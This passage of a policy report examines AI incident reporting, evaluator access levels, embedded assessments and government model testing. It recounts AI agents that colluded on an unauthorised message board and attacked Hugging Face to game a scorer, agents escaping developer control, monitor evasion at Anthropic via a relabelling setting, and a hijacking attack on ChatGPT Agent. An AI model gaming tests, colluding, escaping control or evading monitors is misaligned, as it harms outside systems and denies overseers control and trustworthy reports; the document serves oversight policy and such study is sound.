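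The investigator would also have to secure the evidence. OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, nine days after activity on it had peaked. Most of the agents' records were incomplete, partly because their software environments had been reset. Even OpenAI's researchers could no longer query the research model. An order to preserve the model and the logs, issued as soon as OpenAI admitted its role, might have saved some of this evidence.

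### What the outside investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues explained much of what the agents did and why. ExploitGym estimates that roughly 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found each other and shared the work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and apparently less to steal answers. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board joined it, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical.

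These findings point to specific remedies. A developer can remove impossible tasks, give agents a way to report them, and check that supposedly isolated agents cannot communicate. A regulator could not have identified these remedies from OpenAI's seven bullet points alone.

However, the terms of the investigation left large gaps. OpenAI set the dates, and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigation excluded the extent of the security damage, how training had produced the behaviour, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded earlier incidents, going back to May, in which agents had used unauthorised message boards. A regulator would most want answers on these points before letting such tests resume.

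OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, and saw about 1,300 agent records and 1.2 million message-board entries. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

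The investigators needed that access because nobody could read so much material in six days. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and checked samples by hand. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The headline counts are probably sound, since several kinds of data support them, but the accounts of what individual agents intended deserve more caution.

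In late July, soon after OpenAI admitted its role, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR said, independent researchers would conduct or review those investigations. A regulator could require this and choose the investigator and the questions itself.

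### California's lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states first demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also issued subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, and sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The laws cited on the title page are California's long-standing statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking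 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct.

The most useful fact in the complaint for other regulators is that, according to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages do not define "lost control", and many of these cases may have been trivial. But officials obtained the figure by investigating, months after the first public reports, and still lack details of most of the cases. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

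These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all confirmed break-ins by their own models, which gives that last point some support. This is also a reason for reporting rules to apply to every developer, because a lawsuit produces evidence about only one.

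### When reports give false comfort

In the summer of 2026, a Cal OES official who relied on mandatory reports alone could have received no report of the Hugging Face attack, one of the most serious AI incidents so far. By the office's own reading of the law, OpenAI had no duty to report it.

A wider definition of a critical safety incident would help. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress whose definition does not require actual harm. The draft leaves out models that deceive their developers, however, so a state that copied it would gain reports of harmless incidents but lose reports of deception. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission or interferes with its own monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's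 *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Wider definitions produce more reports, and regulators could miss a serious one among 80 trivial ones. To make serious events easier to spot, regulators can ask for a brief log entry for each event and a full report only for the worst. The log should state whether the model acted outside its permissions, who discovered the event and how long that took. The last two are especially informative, because a developer that keeps learning of its failures from the people harmed has a monitoring problem.

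Vague and selective reports are harder to deal with. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement in August about the speed of its research left out the company's own doubts, and a developer could probably defend a statement like it. An official has to see the private estimate to catch such an omission.

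A regulator therefore needs the power to ask follow-up questions and obtain original records, and should use it on a few randomly chosen reports as well as the alarming ones. It can also compare a developer's account with those of victims, whistleblowers and outside investigators. Officials could check OpenAI's version against Hugging Face's 23-page account, but when a failure stays inside the company, there is no outside victim to provide a second account.

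## What access evaluators need

Outside evaluators can provide a second account alongside the developer's, but only of what the developer lets them see. A tester who types questions into a chatbot can learn whether it answers dangerous ones. The tester has to examine the company's systems and talk to its staff to learn whether the company would notice one of its AI agents misbehaving. Deeper access costs the developer more and creates more ways for secrets to leak, so an official should decide what question to answer before requesting it.

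### From the public interface to the model's internals

The simplest form of access is the public interface that any customer uses. It shows how the product treats ordinary users, including which dangerous requests it refuses, but it is a poor guide to the model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few attempts for a reliable result.

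Testers can measure a model's abilities better if they have a version without refusal training and can turn off the software that screens conversations. Comparing this version with the product also shows how much the safeguards achieve. The developer has to prepare this version. It also has to track who uses it, because a dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could use it to plan a real cyberattack.

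A model's raw reasoning helps testers explain a result. It can show whether the model failed because it refused, deliberately underperformed or lacked the skill. Developers can easily provide this reasoning, but a rival that obtained enough of it could use it to train its own model. UK AISI's latest tests also suggest that raw reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

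Testers with black-box access see only what goes into the model and what comes out. If they can also train the model further, they can find out what a determined attacker could make it do. This matters most when customers will be able to train or download the model themselves. The developer has to supply computing power and engineers, and a leak of the testers' training data could be serious because it may show others how to remove the safeguards.

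The model's internals include the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks a forbidden option once in 10,000 tries. Testers who see only its answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the choice comes down to a single word and the model does not reason first, testers who see the probabilities need only one query.

With full white-box access, testers can also read and change the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They can check these for signs that the model is lying or underperforming on purpose. On models with public weights, researchers have used such methods to uncover harmful behaviour they had not found with prompts alone. But the same numbers could help a rival work out the model's size and design, and in extreme cases recover some of its weights.

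Even white-box testers do not need their own copy of the weights, and anyone who took a copy could run the model elsewhere without its safeguards. Testers can send instructions through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each tester needs, and a log of everything testers open. Researchers are also developing tools that let testers analyse a model without exposing its confidential details, but these probably need to be more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

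### The argument over black-box audits

In 2024, outside testers of the leading models mostly had black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. There are far too many possible prompts to try, so testers can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). Testers who see the internals can search for such weaknesses more directly. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the developer's documentation, code, data and internal test results.

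*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it works on any model, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that match how the system behaves in practice. Black-box tests are good evidence of what users will encounter, but weak evidence that no user could get the model to do something worse.

Evaluators have since obtained more, though unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic have let UK AISI and CAISI study several versions of their screening software, along with its scores and known weaknesses. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a model whose weights were private. They proposed three standard levels:

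- Level 1 is black-box access, including versions without safeguards and raw reasoning, with basic information about the model.
- Level 2 adds further training, word probabilities and the screening software's responses, with more detail on the developer's own tests.
- Level 3 adds full internals, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports.

They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so officials could use these levels to make the requirement specific.

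A government must also decide who gets the deepest access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that go beyond black-box access, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. It suggests that private evaluators under public oversight could run black-box tests more efficiently.

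### What an embedded evaluator can examine

Even full access to a model doesn't show evaluators how the company around it operates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) illustrates this with the Hugging Face attack, which arose long before outsiders usually test a model. The damage an agent can do also depends on whether monitors cover its work and how staff respond to a warning.

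In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the developer's offices and have access similar to that of employees who do comparable work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan so far for running one. Charnock is also the lead author of the January paper.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get around the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting removed the label, so the activity was no longer monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed agents that other agents had started, a bug that Anthropic fixed within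 24 hours. Testing the model through an interface would not have found these flaws, because they were in the monitoring systems rather than the model.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to cover at least three areas. One is monitoring, where evaluators would check how much agent activity the monitors cover, how often they catch misconduct, and whether a person sees the warning in time. High overall coverage can still leave out important activity. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can also check what the monitors can read. In METR's experiments, monitors caught an average of 80% of misconduct when they could see an agent's reasoning and 52% when they could not.

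Evaluators can also test the restrictions on internal agents. They can tell a capable model to try to break out of the sealed environment where agents work, and see whether anyone notices. They can also check whether agents hold passwords or computing power they don't need. When the paper came out in September, its authors knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this. Such testing would expose particularly sensitive parts of a company's security.

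Evaluators can study the remaining area, alignment during training, by testing versions of the model saved along the way. Bad behaviour can grow during training and then disappear from view, for example because the model stops writing down the reasoning behind it. During part of OpenAI's training of o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed that rise.

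### Design choices and risks

Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and an evaluator have to make before work starts.

| Choice | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Internal use of AI, or wider matters such as the security of weights | Monitoring, agent restrictions and alignment at a minimum |
| Evidence | Live systems, staff, documents | All of them, with the access of comparable employees |
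| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | By agreement, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Written agreement in advance |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
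| Escalation | Nobody, a senior safety employee, the board or a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and later government for the most serious unresolved cases |

How long access should last is the hardest of these to settle. A visit of fixed length is easier to plan, but the evaluator may run out of time, and the findings go out of date as the company changes its systems. A predictable visit also gives staff time to fix or hide problems beforehand. Some other industries have accepted permanent outside inspectors. US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and keep examiners in the largest banks. But few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and stationing them permanently at AI developers would take them away from other tests.

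Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also become less independent, because they may grow reluctant to embarrass the staff or may hope for a job there. Evaluation organisations can rotate evaluators, have colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings, and require a waiting period before an evaluator joins the developer or a rival. But each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and restrictions on future jobs make recruitment harder in a small field.

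The main security risk is that embedded evaluators learn more than they need to, for instance by overhearing a conversation about an unrelated project. Developers can give them company laptops and separate rooms, and can screen what they take away. For very valuable material, developers could follow the practice in US patent litigation, where lawyers inspect source code on the owner's secured computers, remove no copies, and log every inspection. On-site work can be safer than remote testing, because the developer does not have to send login details for sensitive systems over the internet. But a developer that controls the evaluators' notes also controls their evidence, so an agreement could have a third party hold a sealed copy of the notes.

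Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Their direct evidence, from METR's three weeks at Anthropic and the six-day Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, shows that short, narrow assessments find real problems. Nobody had yet tried the continuous assessment they recommend.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

The heads of both companies promised employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving this access to a METR team, which will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, and says they should hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can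 require redactions of some sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four narrower pilots, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls placed on them. Transluce, a research non-profit, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will study misconduct in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

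NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short. OpenAI gives evaluators the access it considers necessary for each evaluation, whereas Charnock and colleagues would have developers grant any relevant request unless they give a specific reason to refuse. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

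Still, Apollo's part of the programme tests specific claims, such as that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and this approach is worth copying. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends it in general. When a claim is written down, both sides can settle an argument over access to a record by asking whether anyone could confirm or refute the claim without that record.

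All these arrangements are voluntary, and the developers can end them. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside companies.

### Time, publication and legal protection

Testers need enough time to use their access. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones, and they can't read a large number of documents. Access to word probabilities makes up for some of the lost time because each query provides more information. If testing takes longer, the developer may change the model before it ends, so an agreement should give testers the later version too.

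Publication terms determine whether anyone besides the developer and evaluators learns the results. The worst term for the public is an exit clause, which lets a developer block the findings after seeing them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would leave readers knowing only that an assessment took place. They recommend that evaluators control the final text. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely look bad. The evaluators would then state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly proposes maximum transparency as the default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

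Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows several of these principles, with one important exception. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule may prevent an offhand remark from becoming a finding. It also lets OpenAI block publication of evidence that only its employees know, although Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A regulator could require evaluators to give it the full text of their report in confidence, including anything the company would not confirm.

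Testers also need legal protection, because their work can look like an attack. They write jailbreaks, try to break out of sealed systems and collect dangerous answers. A developer could sue them or close their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for legal and technical "safe harbors" against this, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. A developer can provide one by contract, promising not to take legal action over good-faith testing within an agreed scope. That promise binds only the developer, so if a model under test breaks into another company's systems, as has happened several times this year, that company could still sue. Legislators could offer wider protection, on condition that testers take proper precautions.

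Evaluators' records also create legal risk for the developer. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and AI companies may fear that lawyers will obtain evaluators' notes in the same way. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the developer of any legal demand for their notes, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep the notes confidential. These agreements should not prevent evaluators from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

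### A worked access request

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards will stop people from using a new model for serious cyberattacks. A regulator could ask it to give an evaluator the following:

1. The model as customers will receive it, for at least 20 business days before release and without the usual limits on the number of requests. Testers will try to get past the safeguards.
2. The same model without safeguards, on a secure connection. Testers need to know that it can carry out the attacks that the safeguards are meant to stop.
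3. The screening software's score for every test request, and a switch for each layer of protection. These show which layer stopped an attack and by how much.
4. The raw reasoning from both versions, so that testers can tell a refusal from a failed attempt.
5. Permission to train the model further, if customers will have it too.
6. On-site access to records of when each safeguard was running on the developer's existing products and which customers it covered, a sample of flagged conversations with names removed, and interviews with the staff who review them.
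7. A written promise of legal protection, and the right to publish the findings with only security-sensitive details removed.

Evaluators need to test the model both with and without its safeguards to judge how well the safeguards work. Suppose the protected model completes 2 of 50 attack tasks. If the unprotected model completes 40, the safeguards have stopped most of what the model could do. If the unprotected model completes only 3, the protected model's score provides almost no evidence about the safeguards, because there was hardly anything for them to stop.

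The request does not include the model's weights, activations or training data. White-box access could help testers find weaknesses faster, but the attackers in question will not have it. If the developer plans to release the weights, the regulator should also request white-box access, since attackers would then have it too.

If a developer agrees to the first five items but refuses the sixth, the evaluator can report how well the safeguards resisted its own attacks, but not whether they were running for every customer or whether anyone acted on the warnings. A tester whose requests went through working classifiers would not have noticed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. The regulator should record that the developer's claim was only partly tested and state which part was tested.

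## Testing models inside government

A government that tests models with its own staff does not have to accept a developer's account of what a model can do. It can also draw on knowledge that private testers lack, such as how foreign intelligence services break into networks. But government testers in Britain and the United States see unreleased models only because developers let them. Since June 2026, the American testers have also had little freedom to tell the public what they find.

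### From agreement to publication

A government test of an unreleased model starts with an agreement. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. They cover tests before and after release, and developers may provide models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also provided for access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

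The developer then gives the testers access, and they run what they can in the time available. UK AISI had four days when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

Testers tell the developer what they found before they publish any results, and this private feedback may improve safety more than the public report does. In September 2025, OpenAI described one such exchange, in which CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. But CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports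 of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

Neither institute could have ordered these repairs, but OpenAI had good reason to make them. Voluntary feedback works well when a developer can fix the problem cheaply, but much less well when evaluators find that a finished model should not go on sale.

A government needs no agreement with the developer to test a model whose weights are public. CAISI downloaded several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published its results in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The gap is too large to be chance, but the American models may have had help from their developers' screening software, which a downloaded model lacks.

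The British and American institutes sometimes work together. According to NIST, they ran a joint pre-release test under their earlier names. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes their preliminary finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks.

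### Executive Order 14409

President Trump changed the American arrangements on June 2, 2026, by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to consult other officials and set up two things. The NSA is the country's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

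The agencies had to create a classified benchmarking process to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

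The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

The order's wording limits what the tests can achieve. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. This helps because testers see the model while the developer can still change it. But 30 days is a maximum and there is no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. A full 30 days contains about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

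The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The access period depends on a planned release, so it would never begin for a model that a developer kept for internal use. The models that most worried staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in November were internal models.

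The order is unclear about who decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold. It describes the benchmark and the threshold, then states that the NSA director makes "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. Since the order names nobody else to judge individual models, the natural reading is that the NSA director does both.

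In July, the Congressional Research Service said a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems a target for hackers.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework almost on time. On August 3, a White House official told Reuters that the details of the tests were final but did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House discussed the framework with companies the next day. It did not plan to release the document to anyone outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under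 wraps* (2026).

The order does not require this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material did not have to be broadcast to everyone. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models the framework covers.

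According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the August meetings said that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They also said that it does not clearly define "state of the art" and excludes open models. If they are right, the government has left out the models for which an early test matters most, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers would probably not have joined a voluntary American scheme anyway, so the exclusion matters mainly for American companies that release weights.

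It is also unclear which companies take part. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A state official in California therefore cannot find out whether the federal government has examined a model, let alone what it found.

Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which also matters to allies. The framework did not stop at least one such exchange, since UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If an American rule forbade this sharing, UK AISI would lose most of its pre-release work, because the leading closed models come from American companies.

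Conner also calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order's text suggests otherwise, but a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that can hurt it in other ways. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes. The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

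The White House added another voluntary arrangement on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were following it.

### CAISI after June 2026

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, those officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had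 given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Members of both parties objected. On June 26, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that CAISI's public findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had reportedly been blocked from publishing assessments and why it had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

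The pause was partial at first. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July, a month after the reported instruction. Khanna's complaint about the newest evaluations of Chinese models was only that they no longer covered propaganda and censorship. But by November 8, the unit had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

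Its leadership was unstable too. In April, the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST then became acting head, and the unit still had no permanent head in November.

The unit began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the unit tests only future systems. Documents from before the latest change, including the agreements with developers, use the older name.

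In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the unit's senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account in November and described the new reporting line as informal. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money.

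A tester with the president's attention can get a warning acted on quickly. But when a company is in a public dispute with the president, few people will trust the tester's bad result for that company, or its good result for a rival, unless the tester can show its evidence. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the testing unit in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the unit harder to rename or sideline, but would protect its findings only if Congress also gave it the right to publish them.

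### How much of a government test should be secret

Governments have the same good reasons as developers to keep test questions and working attack methods secret. They also have reason to hide the exact threshold, because a developer that knows the threshold may tune a model to score just below it.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) gives an example of limited secrecy. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, worked with the unit on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them, but published overall results for about 30 frontier models. The models answered about half of the questions accurately, and the best model about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised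 that a question could have a harmful use. Scale sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in arguing that governments need their own private tests, but its argument about leaked questions is sound.

UK AISI's report on Zero Energy shows that a government can be open about a hacking test too. The institute published the success rates, the costs and the conditions without giving attackers instructions. It also disclosed its mistake with the router settings, so readers could lower their estimate of what the models had achieved. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified test, the developer might receive a wrong designation, and nobody outside the process could notice.

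Under a sensible rule, the agency would keep the questions, the threshold and the attack methods secret and publish the rest. That could include the model and version, the test dates, the number of runs, which safeguards were on, and the main conclusion with its limits. If even the conclusion would help an enemy, the agency could delay publishing it for a fixed period. Without some public record, a company could advertise that the government had tested its model, and customers could not tell whether the test was thorough or brief.

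### Testing as a legal power

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the developer. It may do so when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the act, or to investigate an EU-wide risk, especially after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

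This power is much stronger than any that CAISI or UK AISI has, but it is designed for investigations. The act mainly covers models already on the EU market, and the Commission needs a reason to start an evaluation. The power is therefore better suited to checking a suspicious claim than to examining every new model before release. The Commission also needs staff who can carry out the evaluation, or outside experts who do not work for the developer.

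| Arrangement | Must the developer give access? | When the tests happen | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No, it agrees to | Before and after release | Selected reports |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | No, it agrees to | Before and after release | Reports until mid-2026, then very little |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, it volunteers | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The order, but not the framework, benchmark or threshold |
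| European Commission | Yes, after a formal request | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | What the act's confidentiality rules allow |

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would go further than any of these by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft, and the news site Transformer reported in December that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Permanent evaluators could see models that a company never plans to release. Neither the executive order nor an investigation after release is likely to cover those models. Unlike the teams from METR and Apollo now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, the government evaluators would not have to leave if the developer no longer wanted them there.

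Besides the usual risks of long-term inspection, companies would worry that government evaluators could expose their trade secrets to an administration that also buys AI and sometimes has disputes with its suppliers. Congress could reduce that worry by limiting what evaluators may share with other agencies and for what purposes.

### Public or private testers

One body can write a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to develop a test. A government can write it itself, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy. It can work with a contractor, as CAISI did on DualChem. It can give a grant to a third party, such as a university laboratory, or leave the work to the AI company. A government could, for example, pay specialists to write a chemistry test and have its own staff run it on unreleased models, so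 that the specialists would never see the models.

The case for public testers is strongest where the information is most sensitive. For example, the people who write a test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons need to know the correct answers, which in many countries only staff with security clearance may know. A private firm could employ such people, but the government would still have to decide whom to clear and supervise what they did with the answers. Because of this sensitivity, Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to take part in tests that go beyond black-box access. They thought private auditors under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security.

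Public testers also do not need the developer's business. A private evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may lose its next contract or its free access to models.

Supporters of private auditing reply that government moves too slowly and has too few skilled people to keep up with a technology that changes within months. CAISI's year is good evidence for this view. The unit lost two directors between April and July, on a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It then had to share its work with a new process run by other agencies. A private evaluator can hire in weeks and pay more, and the White House cannot easily forbid it to publish.

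But the same evidence shows a failure of American administration more than a limit on what governments can do. UK AISI is also a government body, yet it builds its own hacking tests and reported on GPT-6.2 Astra within three weeks of testing it. Private evaluators have had trouble getting access for reasons unrelated to their skill, as Apollo has at OpenAI. The skill and speed of government testing depend on how a government hires and how far it protects its testers from politics.

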